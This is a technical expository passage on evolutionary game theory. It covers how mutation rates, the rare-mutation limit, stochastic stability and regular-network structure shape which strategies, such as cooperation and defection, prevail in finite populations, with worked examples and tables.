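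In 2006, Traulsen and colleagues found a critical rate of $1/(N+2)$ for the Moran process, about twice the rate for the Fermi rule. When payoffs are equal, the Fermi rule accepts only half of the proposed changes, so chance drives the population towards the edges half as fast, and half as much mutation is enough to counteract this. If either member of a pair may copy the other, the factor of two disappears and the same calculation gives $1/(N+1)$.

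They checked the three regimes by simulating 100 individuals for $10^8$ steps. At a mutation rate of 0.005 the population spent most of its time near the two uniform states, at about 0.01 the distribution was nearly flat, and at higher rates it was centred on an even mix. They attributed a slight dip towards the edges of the "flat" distribution to the small population. However, detailed balance for the Moran process gives an exactly flat distribution at a mutation rate of $1/(N+2)$ for every $N$. Rounding the rate from $1/102$ up to 0.01 would make the end states about 7% less likely than the middle, which may fully explain the dip.

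For $d$ strategies the critical rate is $1/(N+d)$, where the rate is now that of each particular switch from one strategy to another. With three strategies and 60 individuals, the theory and the simulations differed by at most about 2% at a rate of 0.05 and 6% at 0.005.

Selection skews these distributions toward defection. Traulsen and colleagues simulated a donation game with benefit 1, cost 0.25, $w=0.2$ and a mutation rate of 0.01. With 50 individuals, this rate is below the critical value, and the distribution has a high peak at universal defection and a lower one at universal cooperation. With 10,000 individuals, the same rate is a hundred times the critical value, and the distribution has one peak, at 14% cooperators, which is the rest point of the deterministic equation. The effect of a given mutation rate therefore depends on the population size $N$.

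### The running example: right mean, wrong shape

The worked example has $\mu=0.001$, a fifth of its critical rate. The deterministic equation put the rest point at 1.96% cooperators, or about two individuals out of 100, but the number of cooperators does not stay near two.

While cooperators are rare, one can treat them as a small population with immigration. Mutation supplies new cooperators at a rate $\nu=N\mu=0.1$ per unit of time. Each existing cooperator gains an imitator at a rate of about $\beta=0.474$ and reverts to defection at a rate of about $\delta=0.525$. (Both figures include small corrections for mutation.) This is the linear birth-death-immigration process, and detailed balance solves it exactly:

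$$\text{mean}=\frac{\nu}{\delta-\beta}\approx1.9,\qquad \psi_0=\Big(1-\frac{\beta}{\delta}\Big)^{\nu/\beta}\approx0.61.$$

So the population contains 1.9 cooperators on average and none at all 61% of the time. The full master equation, with individuals also meeting themselves, confirms this picture:

| Method | Mean number of cooperators | Time with no cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic equation | 1.96 | never |
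| Birth-death-immigration process | 1.93 | 61% |
| Master equation, 101 states | 2.23 | 60% |

The deterministic equation gives roughly the right mean number of cooperators, though 12% too low. The gap arises because selection acts slightly less strongly against each cooperator in the rare large groups. The equation doesn't capture how widely the number varies. The population contains exactly two cooperators only 6% of the time. It contains more than ten for another 6% of the time, and these periods account for half of the mean.

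At the same mutation rate but without selection, the population would be all defectors 19% of the time and all cooperators 19% of the time. With selection, it is all defectors 60% of the time and all cooperators about 0.003% of the time. Universal defection is therefore stable in the new sense, though not as strongly as one might expect from a cooperator's tiny fixation probability.

### A small chain between uniform states

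When mutations are so rare that each mutant's fate is settled before the next one appears, the population's history is a series of jumps from one uniform state to another. A jump needs a mutant to appear and then to succeed. With two strategies the population jumps from all A to all B with probability $\mu\rho_B$ per step, where $\rho_B$ is the fixation probability of a lone B, and back with probability $\mu\rho_A$. Balancing the two jumps gives the long-run shares

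$$\text{all A}:\ \frac{\rho_A}{\rho_A+\rho_B},\qquad \text{all B}:\ \frac{\rho_B}{\rho_A+\rho_B}.$$

Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, proved that this shortcut is exact in the limit for any number of strategies. They assume that without mutation the population always ends up uniform, that a second simultaneous mutant is much rarer than the first, and that the small chain has a single stationary distribution. They prove the result by looking at the full process only when the population is uniform. As $\mu$ goes to zero, the probability of moving from one uniform population to another approaches the chance of a mutation times the chance that the mutant takes over. The population spends a share of time proportional to $\mu$ in states where two strategies coexist, and even less where three do, so what happens when three strategies mix has no effect on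 the limit.

*Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"* (McAvoy, 2015) gives another proof that covers some processes in which the population can't reach every state from every other.

*Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (Veller and Hayward, 2015) extends the method to several populations that play different roles, such as buyers and sellers. Two populations of 20 with four strategies each have about three million possible states, but the method needs only the 16 in which both are uniform. The fixation probabilities are also simpler than in a single population. While a mutant strategy spreads or dies out in one population, the other stays uniform, so the mutant's payoff doesn't depend on how common it is.

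Under the Fermi rule with self-meetings, the ratio of the two shares has a simple form:

$$\frac{\rho_B}{\rho_A}=\exp\!\Big[\frac{w(N-1)}{2}\,(c+d-a-b)\Big].$$

The population spends more time in all B if $c+d>a+b$, that is, if B is risk dominant. This condition comes from comparing $\rho_B$ with $\rho_A$, the chance of a takeover in the other direction, whereas the replacement test of the previous section compares $\rho_B$ with the neutral value $1/N$.

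The next table applies the method to three games in which the residents pass the linear test, with $N=100$ and $w=0.1$.

| Residents and mutants | $\lambda$ without mutation | $\rho_B$ | Long-run share of residents as $\mu\to0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| defectors, cooperators (donation game) | −0.050 | $4.8\times10^{-6}$ | 99.995% |
| payoffs (1, 1, 0, 5) | −0.050 | 0.0118 | 0.00004% |
| always defect, tit-for-tat (ten rounds) | −0.045 | 0.056 | below $10^{-30}$ |

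All three eigenvalues are negative and nearly equal, yet only the defectors in the donation game persist in the long run. The other two resident populations resist almost every mutant, but eventually a mutant takes over, and the new residents are far harder to replace.

### How long the long run is

The long-run share of time spent in each state is of little use if the process takes too long to approach it. The master equation multiplies the vector of probabilities by the same matrix at every step, so the matrix's eigenvalues show how quickly the effect of the starting state fades. The largest eigenvalue is 1, and its eigenvector is the stationary distribution. The components along the other eigenvectors shrink, and the one for the second-largest eigenvalue shrinks most slowly. The distance between that eigenvalue and 1 is the *spectral gap*, and its inverse is the relaxation time.

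For the two-state chain, the second eigenvalue is $1-\mu(\rho_A+\rho_B)$. In the running example, the gap between this eigenvalue and 1 is $0.001\times0.0952$, so the relaxation time is about 10,500 steps, or 105 units of time. The full master equation gives about 11,000 steps. If all payoffs were equal, the gap would be exactly $2\mu/N$ and the relaxation time would be 50,000 steps.

This figure applies to a population that starts as all cooperators and has to wait for a defector whose descendants survive. If the population starts as all defectors, the distribution settles in two or three thousand steps, at roughly the rate $\lambda$ predicts.

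With payoffs (1, 1, 0, 5), relaxation takes about 85,000 steps at the same mutation rate. In a population of 1,000, the process favours the mutants even more strongly in the long run, but takeovers are so rare that an observer will probably see only the "unstable" residents.

Black, Traulsen and Galla (2012), in *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics*, measure the same thing with the mixing time, which is how long the probabilities take to come within a chosen distance of the stationary distribution. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all states. They study two symmetric games with 100 individuals and a mutation rate at which the stationary distribution is flat without selection.

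- In a coexistence game, where each strategy does best against the other ($a=d=1$, $b=c=2$), stronger selection shortens the mixing time because it pulls every starting state towards the same even mix.
- In a coordination game ($a=d=2$, $b=c=1$), stronger selection lengthens it. The population quickly settles near the closer uniform state and then takes a time that grows exponentially with $N$ to cross to the other.

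Fixation times without mutation follow the opposite pattern. Selection speeds up fixation in the coordination game and slows it in the coexistence game. A short fixation time therefore does not mean that a population's state soon stops depending on its history.

### Switching between nearly stable states

In coordination games with mutation, the deterministic equation has two stable rest points, one near each uniform state. A finite population stays close to one of them for a long time and then, through a run of luck, crosses to the other. DeVille and Galiardi (2015), in *Finite-size effects and switching times for Moran dynamics with mutation*, worked out how long that takes. If $x_-$ is the rest point where the population starts and $x_0$ is the unstable one it has to cross, the mean waiting time is, apart from a factor that varies slowly with $N$,

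$$\tau\sim e^{N[\Psi(x_0)-\Psi(x_-)]},\qquad \Psi(x)=\int_0^x\ln\frac{T^-(y)}{T^+(y)}\,dy.$$

The population sits in a valley of $\Psi$, and chance has to carry it over a hill. The slope of $\Psi$ at each point is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a step back to that of a step forward. The wait grows roughly as the exponential of $N$ times the height of the hill, so doubling the population roughly squares the wait.

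Mutation lowers the barrier between stable states. In DeVille and Galiardi's example, the payoffs are $a=4$, $b=1$, $c=3$ and $d=2$, and mutation happens at birth. For $\mu$ up to 0.083, there are two stable rest points with an unstable even mix between them. Above about 0.086, the even mix is the only rest point, so the population no longer has two stable states to switch between.

They compared the formula with 1,000 simulated runs of a population of 1,000. In this example they could simulate only mutation rates of 0.06 and above, because the waits at lower rates were too long. The formula's prediction fell inside the simulation's confidence interval at the lower simulated rates, but outside it as $\mu$ approached the value where the two states merge. The smooth Fokker-Planck approximation gives a slightly different landscape, which is strictly wrong for very large $N$. Its predictions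 were still indistinguishable from the formula's in every case they could simulate, and the two stayed close even where both missed the simulated result.

### How rare is rare enough?

For the running example at $\mu=0.001$, the two-state chain gives the right relaxation time but a badly wrong distribution. The master equation gives a uniform population 60% of the time, not all the time as in the two-state chain.

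Wu and colleagues worked out how small $\mu$ has to be. They measure the error by the same distance that defines the mixing time, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. For games without stable coexistence, the error stays below $\varepsilon$ if $\mu$ is below $\varepsilon$ divided by a quantity of order $N\ln N$. Keeping $\mu$ below $1/(N\ln N)$ is not enough to make the error small. For $N=100$ that threshold is 0.0022, about twice the running example's mutation rate, yet the running example's error is 0.40. Reducing its error to 0.05 needs $\mu$ near 0.0001, and reducing it to 0.01 needs about 0.00002, close to what $\varepsilon/(N\ln N)$ gives.

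In these games a mutant takes over or dies out in a time of at most order $N\ln N$, so mutation must be rare enough that the next mutant does not appear before then.

This reasoning fails for coexistence games, because the wait for one of the two strategies to vanish grows exponentially with $N$. Wu and colleagues show that for these games the method requires $\mu$ to be below a bound of order $N^{-1/2}e^{-N}$. At $N=100$ that is about $4\times10^{-45}$, far below the mutation rate of any real population. This bound holds for a fixed, fairly strong selection intensity. If $Nw$ stays near 1 as $N$ grows, the bound is of order $1/(N\ln N)$ for coexistence games too. In the symmetric coexistence game above, selection multiplies the weight of the even mix by about $e^{wN/4}$ compared with the uniform states. With $N=100$ this factor is about 12 at $w=0.1$ and $7\times10^{10}$ at $w=1$.

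*Stability and robustness analysis of cooperation cycles driven by destructive agents* (Requejo, Camacho and colleagues, 2012) examines mutation rates past these limits in a public goods game with "jokers", who contribute nothing, take nothing and damage the common pot. Defectors beat cooperators, jokers beat defectors, and cooperators can invade jokers if the pot grows enough. If individuals copy only those who earn more, invasions always succeed in the direction of this cycle and never in reverse, so in the three-state chain the population spends a third of its time in each uniform state. The simulations agreed with the chain for mutation rates up to somewhere between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$, depending on the update rule. At higher rates, up to between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$, the population spent about as much time in transition as in uniform states. Beyond that, uniform populations were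 very rare and defectors typically dominated.

### Weak selection at any mutation rate

If mutation isn't rare, one can simplify the problem from the other side by making selection very weak. Antal and colleagues start from the neutral distribution, in which each of $n$ strategies has an average share of $1/n$, and calculate how a little selection shifts those averages. Let $a_{ij}$ be the payoff of strategy $i$ against strategy $j$, and let $u$ be the probability that an individual draws a new strategy at random, possibly the one it already has. In a large population strategy $k$ has an average share above $1/n$ if

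$$L_k+Nu\,H_k>0,$$

where

$$L_k=\frac1n\sum_i(a_{kk}+a_{ki}-a_{ik}-a_{ii}),\qquad H_k=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}(a_{kj}-a_{ij}).$$

When mutation is rare, strategies compete two at a time, with one either replacing the other or dying out, and $L_k$ adds up how well $k$ does in these contests. When mutation is frequent, all strategies are always present in nearly equal numbers, and $H_k$ is $k$'s payoff in that mix minus the average payoff. At intermediate rates both terms matter, and $Nu$ sets their relative weight.

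For two strategies the condition reduces to $a+b>c+d$ at every mutation rate, so mutation can change how much more common the leading strategy is, but not which strategy leads. Antal and colleagues note that the same condition holds for any strength of selection under pairwise comparison rules such as the Fermi rule.

With three strategies, changing the mutation rate can change which strategy is most common. Suppose cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma earn 10 from each other and 1 from a defector, while defectors earn 11 from a cooperator and 2 from each other. With only these two strategies, defectors are more common at any mutation rate. Adding loners, who refuse to play so that they and anyone who meets them earn 0, changes this result. Loners do worse than both other types, but a cooperator replaces them much more easily than a defector does, because cooperators earn 10 from each other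 and defectors only 2. Here $L$ is $8/3$ for cooperators and $4/3$ for defectors, while $H$ is 1 and $5/3$. Cooperators are therefore the most common type when $Nu<2$, and defectors are when $Nu>2$. In another three-strategy game, raising the mutation rate alone produces six different rankings of the strategies' frequencies relative to one another and to one third. Simulations of that game with only 30 individuals agreed closely with the formulas, which strictly hold only for large populations.

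In the repeated donation game with $m$ rounds, tit-for-tat is more common than unconditional defection at any mutation rate if $v/s>(2m+1)/(m-1)$, which is 2.33 for ten rounds. Unconditional cooperators never exceed a third of the population when mutation is rare. When mutation is frequent, they can exceed a third if $v/s>(4m-1)/(m-1)$, which is 4.33 for ten rounds.

These results require $Nw$ to be much smaller than 1. In the running example $Nw$ is 10, so the formulas for the size of the shift don't apply, but the two-strategy ranking still does.

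### Stochastic stability

Economists came to the limit of small mutation by a different route, asking which of several equilibria a society would end up in. According to Kamiński, Miękisz and Zaborowski in *Stochastic stability in three-player games*, Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced stochastic stability in 1990. A state is *stochastically stable* if its long-run share of time stays above zero as the mutation rate goes to zero. In most cases they consider, a single state's share goes to one.

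Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob applied this in 1993 to players who move towards whichever strategy currently earns more. Unlike imitators under the Fermi rule, these players adopt the worse strategy only by mutation. One mutant is therefore not enough to upset a strict equilibrium. Enough players must mutate at nearly the same time to push the population over the threshold, and counting how many are needed identifies the stochastically stable state.

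In the stag hunt from the first section, stag hunters earn more only if they make up over three fifths of the population. In a population of 100, it therefore takes about 60 simultaneous mutants to leave the hare equilibrium and about 40 to leave the stag equilibrium. With a mutation rate of $\varepsilon$, these transitions have probabilities of order $\varepsilon^{60}$ and $\varepsilon^{40}$, so the population spends only about $\varepsilon^{20}$ of its time hunting stag, which is $10^{-40}$ at $\varepsilon=0.01$. In general, the population spends most of its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium, since it takes more mutants to leave it.

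Under imitation, neither state's share of the time goes to zero with the mutation rate. In the two-state chain for the same stag hunt, with the Fermi rule and $w=0.1$, the population hunts hare 99.3% of the time and stag 0.7%. A single mutant can start a takeover in either direction, so as mutation becomes rarer, both jumps become rare at the same pace.

Which equilibrium is stochastically stable depends on the details of the model. Kamiński and colleagues report that if players meet in random pairs and judge strategies by the results of those few meetings, as in a model by Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo, the equilibrium with the higher payoff is stochastically stable instead. In the three-player stag hunt that Kamiński and colleagues study, hare hunting is stochastically stable in a population of three and stag hunting in a large one. Taking $\mu$ to zero at a fixed population size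 can also give a different result from letting the population grow first.

### Can mutation select anything?

Counting mutants assumes that mutations are roughly equally likely in every state of the population. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, showed that if mutation rates may depend on the state, one can choose small rates that bring the long-run distribution close to any stationary distribution of the process without mutation. Every strict equilibrium is a rest point of that process, so a suitable choice of mutation rates can select any of them.

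In the stag hunt, suppose that stag hunters experiment less than hare hunters, at rate $\varepsilon^2$ instead of $\varepsilon$. The probability of leaving the stag equilibrium is then about $\varepsilon^{80}$, while the probability of leaving the hare equilibrium is still about $\varepsilon^{60}$. The selected equilibrium therefore switches from hare to stag, even though the payoffs are the same and both mutation rates still go to zero.

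None of the three replies disputes the mathematics. In *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities*, van Damme and Weibull (2002) let players choose how careful to be. According to *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005), these players weigh the loss from a mistake against the effort of avoiding it (the control cost), and so make fewer mistakes in the risk-dominant equilibrium. That is plausible because A is risk dominant exactly when $a-c>d-b$, which means that players lose more from a mistake among A players than among B players. In the stag hunt, a mistaken hare hunter gets 0 instead of 3, and a mistaken stag hunter gets 3 instead of 5. The 2005 article argues that the result comes from players paying attention to these losses and not from the control cost.

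In *Contagion and State Dependent Mutations*, Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi study games in which players interact only with those near them. They prove that for any given pattern of state-dependent mutation, only the risk-dominant equilibrium is selected once the population is large enough. This is because a small cluster of players using the risk-dominant strategy can spread it by contagion, so the number of mutants needed to reach that equilibrium doesn't grow with the population, while the number needed to leave it does.

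The third reply keeps imitation. Fudenberg and Imhof (2007), in *Monotone Imitation Dynamics in Large Populations*, give conditions under which imitation selects a single equilibrium as mutation becomes rare and the population becomes large.

At a fixed population size, though, imitation is more sensitive to mutation rates than the models that Bergin and Lipman criticised. Making mutations ten times as frequent in one direction changes nothing in the limit of those models, but every jump probability in the imitation chain contains its own mutation rate, so the shares shift in proportion. Fudenberg and Imhof's 2006 paper has an example with three strategies, each a strict Nash equilibrium. With ten individuals and equal mutation rates, the population spends 72%, 6% and 22% of its time in the three uniform states. If players of the second strategy mutate a hundred times less often than the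 others, the shares become 10%, 87% and 3%. With 50 individuals the same change barely matters, and the population spends over 91% of its time in the third state in both cases, because the fixation probabilities are so unequal that a hundredfold difference in mutation rates can't offset them.

The result in the running example is similarly hard to overturn. The population would spend equal time in universal cooperation and universal defection only if defectors experimented with cooperation about 20,000 times as often as cooperators experimented with defection.

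## Payoffs from neighbours on a regular network

In the models so far, anyone can meet anyone. Here, individuals sit on a network and play with, and pass strategies to, only their neighbours. On a *regular* network each individual has the same number of neighbours, the degree $k$. Unless stated otherwise, a payoff in this section is the sum over an individual's $k$ games.

Comparing $c$ with $a$ is then no longer enough, because mutants can be rare in the population and still have mutant neighbours.

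### Rare mutants with mutant neighbours

A mutant's offspring takes over a neighbouring site, and so does the strategy of a mutant whom a neighbour copies. Any mutant that has just reproduced therefore has a mutant next to it, however few mutants there are elsewhere. Let $q$ be the probability that a random neighbour of a random mutant is also a mutant. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, work out how such local frequencies change. For rare mutants and very weak selection, their equation reduces to

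$$\frac{dq}{dt}=\frac2k\,(1-q)\,\big(1-(k-1)q\big),$$

where each individual reproduces once on average per unit of time (a generation). Mutants scattered at random start at $q=0$, and $q$ then climbs to $1/(k-1)$ and stays there. With $k=3$ it reaches 0.33 after one generation and 0.49 after five, close to its limit of one half. The fraction of mutants, $x$, does not appear in the equation, so the clusters form just as fast when mutants are one in a million.

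The total number of mutants hardly changes while clusters form. Without selection, a mutant is as likely to be replaced as to reproduce, so the expected number stays constant. Most of the scattered mutants leave no descendants, and the few surviving lineages form the clusters.

Only sites where a mutant and a resident are neighbours affect the growth of $x$, because a mutant that replaces another mutant leaves $x$ unchanged. One neighbour of a mutant at such a boundary is a resident, and each of the other $k-1$ is a mutant with probability $1/(k-1)$. On average, one of these $k-1$ neighbours is therefore a mutant, whatever the degree $k$.

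### Three closures and one game

An exact description of the network must give the strategy at every site, so there are $2^N$ possible states. A manageable equation requires a *closure*, which approximates a mutant's surroundings from a few numbers such as $x$ and $q$. The choice of closure can determine the result of the test. The table compares three closures for the payoffs $(a,b,c,d)=(1,3,2,0)$ on a network with $k=3$.

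| Closure | Resident's side | Mutant's side | With (1, 3, 2, 0), $k=3$ | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent neighbours | $a$ | $c$ | 1 against 2 | unstable |
| Lone mutant and its neighbour | $(k-1)a+b$ | $kc$ | 5 against 6 | unstable |
| Pair approximation, birth-death updating | $(k-1)a+b$ | $(k-1)c+d$ | 5 against 4 | stable |

Assuming independent neighbours is equivalent to redrawing everyone's neighbours at random before each round of games, which gives the well-mixed population again. The lone-mutant closure is more accurate because it includes the mutant's effect on the residents who compete with it. Each of those residents earns 3 from the mutant and 1 from each of two other residents. Under birth-death updating, where fit individuals reproduce and their offspring replace a random neighbour, comparing the mutant with these residents is exact for the first event in the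 mutant's life.

A prediction based on the lone mutant's payoff is wrong from the second event on. When the lone mutant reproduces, parent and offspring become neighbours and earn nothing from each other. Each earns $2+2+0=4$, while the residents around them still earn 5. According to the equation for $q$, scattered mutants keep their advantage for only about 0.6 generations, then decline at a rate of $w/2$ per generation. This decline is slow under weak selection but does not stop.

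Ohtsuki and Nowak (2008), in *Evolutionary stability on graphs*, use this game as an example. They attribute the residents' success to a resident earning 3 against a mutant, while the mutant earns only 2. That can't be the full reason, because the resident's other two games bring its total to only 5, below the lone mutant's 6. The deciding factor is that mutants earn 0 from each other.

In their second example, $(2,0,1,3)$, residents in a well-mixed population are safe against a few mutants, because 2 is more than 1. The lone-mutant closure gives the same result (4 against 3). But in pair approximation, mutants at a boundary earn 5 against 4 for the residents, so they spread. Residents earn nothing from a neighbouring mutant, while mutants earn 3 from one another. A strategy can therefore resist invasion on a network without being a Nash equilibrium, as in the first game, and a strict Nash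 equilibrium can be invaded, as in the second.

### The replicator equation on a network

Pair approximation tracks how often each pair of strategies occurs side by side and ignores anything beyond pairs. In Ohtsuki and Nowak's version, the chance that your neighbour plays B depends on your own strategy but not on the strategies of your other neighbours. The derivation takes four steps.

1. Write equations for the global fractions $x_i$ of the strategies and for the local frequencies $q_{i|j}$, the chance that a neighbour of a $j$ player plays $i$.

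2. Compare their speeds. Selection changes the global fractions at a rate proportional to $w$, whereas the local frequencies change even without selection. For small $w$ one can therefore hold $x_i$ fixed while the local frequencies settle:
$$q_{i|j}=\frac{(k-2)\,x_i+\delta_{ij}}{k-1},$$
where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. With one rare mutant strategy this gives $q=1/(k-1)$.

3. Go through every possible neighbourhood of an updating individual, with probabilities taken from these local frequencies. Work out the chance that each strategy gains or loses a player, and keep the terms of order $w$.

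4. Collect the terms. What remains has the form of the ordinary replicator equation, but with the payoff $a_{ij}+b_{ij}$ in place of $a_{ij}$.

The added matrix $b_{ij}$ describes competition between neighbours. For two strategies it reduces to one number $h$, which raises the payoff $b$ to $b+h$, lowers $c$ to $c-h$, and leaves $a$ and $d$ unchanged. A resident therefore resists invasion if $a>c-h$.

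The value of $h$ depends on how strategies spread. *Birth-death* updating is the Moran process with the offspring replacing a random neighbour. In *death-birth* updating a random individual dies and its neighbours compete for the empty site in proportion to fitness. In *imitation* updating a random individual either keeps its strategy or takes that of a neighbour, again in proportion to fitness. The three values are

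$$h_{\text{birth-death}}=\frac{a+b-c-d}{k-2},$$
$$h_{\text{death-birth}}=\frac{(k+1)a+b-c-(k+1)d}{(k+1)(k-2)},$$
$$h_{\text{imitation}}=\frac{(k+3)a+3b-3c-(k+3)d}{(k+3)(k-2)}.$$

The payoffs $a$ and $d$ appear in the corrections because players of the same strategy cluster. The payoffs $b$ and $c$ appear because each player affects the payoffs of the neighbours it competes with, so a strategy can gain by lowering them. The two effects have equal weight under birth-death updating, while under death-birth updating clustering has $k+1$ times the weight of the other effect. All three corrections vanish as $k$ grows. In a zero-sum game, $b_{ij}$ is proportional to $a_{ij}$, so the corrections change the speed of selection but not its direction. The formulas require $k>2$, so a ring, where $k=2$, needs a separate calculation.

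For the payoffs $(1,3,2,0)$ with $k=3$ and birth-death updating, $h=2$ and the transformed payoffs are $(1,5,0,0)$. In a well-mixed population, the mutants would spread until they made up a quarter of the population. On the network, A does better than B at every mix. This effect occurs only on very sparse networks. At $k=4$ the transformed payoffs of A and B against A are equal, and from $k=5$ on the mutants invade.

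With more than two strategies, the residents still face each kind of mutant separately. Rare mutants of different kinds are hardly ever neighbours, because $q_{i|j}$ with $i \neq j$ goes to zero as $x_i$ does.

### Stability conditions for three update rules

Inserting $h$ into $a>c-h$ gives the conditions for A to resist B:

| Update rule | A resists B if | In the donation game, cooperators resist defectors if |
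|---|---|---|
| birth-death | $(k-1)a+b>(k-1)c+d$ | never |
| death-birth | $(k^2-1)a+b>(k^2-k-1)c+(k+1)d$ | $v/s>k$ |
| imitation | $(k^2+2k-3)a+3b>(k^2+k-3)c+(k+3)d$ | $v/s>k+2$ |

Ohtsuki and Nowak's 2008 paper shows where these come from by treating the mutants as a half-line of B players in a population of A players. The mutant at the tip has one mutant neighbour and $k-1$ resident neighbours, which is what a mutant at a boundary has on average. If the tip is more likely to retreat than to advance, A is stable.

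Under birth-death updating, the tip advances when the last mutant's offspring replaces its resident neighbour and retreats when that neighbour's offspring replaces the last mutant, so we compare the payoffs of these two individuals. In the donation game with cooperators as the mutants, the cooperator at the tip receives one benefit from the cooperator behind it, and the defector in front receives one benefit from the cooperator at the tip. These benefits cancel, so the cooperator's payoff is lower by $ks$ for any $v$.

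Death-birth updating changes who competes. When a defector at the tip dies, the cooperator at the tip, who earns $v-ks$, competes for the empty site with $k-1$ defectors on the far side, who have no cooperating neighbours and earn nothing. The defector that gained from the cooperator has died, so it does not compete. When the cooperator at the tip dies instead, the cooperator behind it earns $2v-ks$ and competes with defectors who earn $v$. In both cases the cooperators do better if $v>ks$. *Evolutionary Games on Isothermal Graphs* (2019) expresses the same point in a formula, in which selection depends on how an individual's payoff compares with the average payoff two steps away.

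Under imitation, the updating individual also takes part in the contest. A defector that earns $v$ from its cooperating neighbour is less likely to give up defection, which raises the threshold from $k$ to $k+2$. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) anticipated this effect and derived the same three results from fixation probabilities in a large finite population. In the donation game with death-birth updating, $v/s>k$ is therefore also the condition for selection to favour takeover by a single cooperator.

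### The running example on a network

The running example uses the Fermi rule. Restricted to neighbours, it becomes the rule that Ohtsuki and Nowak call pairwise comparison. They show that under weak selection it has the same $h$ as birth-death updating but changes strategy frequencies half as fast. Cooperators therefore can't invade defectors on any regular network covered by the theory, no matter how large the benefit.

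To keep the numbers comparable with the well-mixed case, let payoffs be averages over the $k$ neighbours, as they were there over the whole population. With $k=4$, $s=1$ and $w=0.1$, the weak-selection formulas give these growth rates for a few cooperators among defectors:

| Update rule | $v=3$ | $v=5$ | $v=7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi | −0.033 | −0.033 | −0.033 |
| birth-death | −0.067 | −0.067 | −0.067 |
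| death-birth | −0.017 | +0.017 | +0.050 |
| imitation | −0.032 | −0.011 | +0.011 |

In the well-mixed population, the Fermi rule gave cooperators a growth rate of −0.050. Cooperators decline more slowly on the network because a third of a cooperator's neighbours are also cooperators, so it has fewer contacts with defectors through which either could replace the other. With a mutation rate of 0.001, cooperators would settle at about 3% of a very large population on the network, compared with 2% in the well-mixed case.

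In other games from the earlier sections, residents that resist invasion in a well-mixed population can lose that resistance on a network. Residents with payoffs $(1,1,0,5)$ had the same negative eigenvalue as the defectors of the donation game. On a network with the Fermi rule, they resist invasion only if $k$ is above 5, because a mutant earns 5 from its single mutant neighbour. At $k=4$ the eigenvalue is $+0.008$. Defectors facing tit-for-tat in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs $(10,14,9.1,30)$ and a well-mixed threshold of 5.3% tit-for-tat players, resist invasion only if $0.9\,(k-1)>16$. With 18 neighbours or fewer, tit-for-tat players spread from any starting share.

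The update rule matters for cooperation in other games too. *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* (2019) extends the negative result for birth-death updating to every prisoner's dilemma on every $k$-regular graph. This follows from the table, because defectors earn more than cooperators against both defectors and cooperators. The paper also considers populations divided into competing groups. Cooperation then needs stronger group competition if the groups are networks with birth-death updating than if they are well mixed.

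Death-birth updating allows more varied outcomes. Suppose two cooperators earn 5 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 8 while the cooperator earns 0. With $k=3$, neither uniform state resists invasion, and the population settles at half cooperators. If two cooperators instead earn 15 each, two defectors earn 8 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 16 while the cooperator still earns 0, both uniform states resist invasion, and cooperators take over only if their initial share is above $5/7$.

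A network can also hurt cooperation. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a drift. Each gains $v$ if either shovels, and shovelling costs $s$, which they split if both do it. In a well-mixed population, a few cooperators can always invade defectors. Under birth-death updating on a network, defectors resist invasion if $v/s<(2k-1)/(2k-2)$, a threshold of 1.25 for $k=3$. Ohtsuki and Nowak relate this to simulations by Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli, who found in 2004 that spatial structure often inhibits cooperation in this game.

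The stability of a mixed state depends on the eigenvalues of the transformed game. Ohtsuki and Nowak take a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the mix of all three strategies is unstable without a network, so the population spirals out towards the uniform states. On a network with $k=3$, the real part of the eigenvalues stays positive under birth-death updating but becomes negative under death-birth and imitation updating. Under these two rules the population spirals in towards the mix, even without mutation.

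### Simulations and the trouble with triangles

In their 2008 paper, Ohtsuki and Nowak tested the conditions by simulating 10,000 individuals with $w=0.01$. At the start of each run, they turned 100 random residents into mutants. After five generations, or 50,000 updates, they counted the mutants and averaged this count over 10,000 runs for each setting. An average below 100 means A is stable. They used random regular networks with $k$ from 3 to 6, drawing a new one every 100 runs, and lattices with $k=3$, 4 and 6.

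Each test varies only one payoff. With payoffs $(0,b,1,0)$, the theory predicts that A is stable if $b$ exceeds $k-1$ for birth-death, $k^2-k-1$ for death-birth and $(k^2+k-3)/3$ for imitation updating. At $k=6$ these thresholds are 5, 29 and 13, so the three rules are easy to tell apart. With payoffs $(1,0,0,d)$, the theory predicts that A is stable if $d<k-1$ under all three rules.

On random regular networks the predictions agreed well with the simulations. A small discrepancy is still expected, because the mutants start scattered and their first generation is atypical. For birth-death updating with $k=3$ and payoffs $(0,b,1,0)$, tracking $q$ over the five generations puts the crossover at $b\approx2.25$ instead of 2. A longer run would reduce this effect, but random fluctuations would also make the average noisier.

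On lattices the agreement got worse as the loops got shorter:

| Lattice | Shortest loop | Agreement with pair approximation |
|---|---|---|
| $k=3$ | 6 steps | very good |
| $k=4$ | 4 steps | fairly good |
| $k=6$ | 3 steps | poor |

Pair approximation is exact only on an infinite tree, where two neighbours of the same individual are connected only through that individual. A large random regular network is locally similar to a tree because its loops are mostly long. But on the lattice with $k=6$, any two adjacent individuals share two neighbours. A resident next to a mutant is therefore likely to touch other members of the same cluster, while the approximation gives it just one mutant neighbour. As a result, the approximation miscalculates the payoff of residents at the boundary and the balance between $a$ and $b$.

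The failure on the lattice does not undermine the rule $v/s>k$. *Evolutionary Games on Isothermal Graphs* derives the exact condition for the donation game with death-birth updating and weak selection in a finite population. For $k$ equally strong links per individual it is

$$\frac vs>\frac{N-2}{N/k-2}.$$

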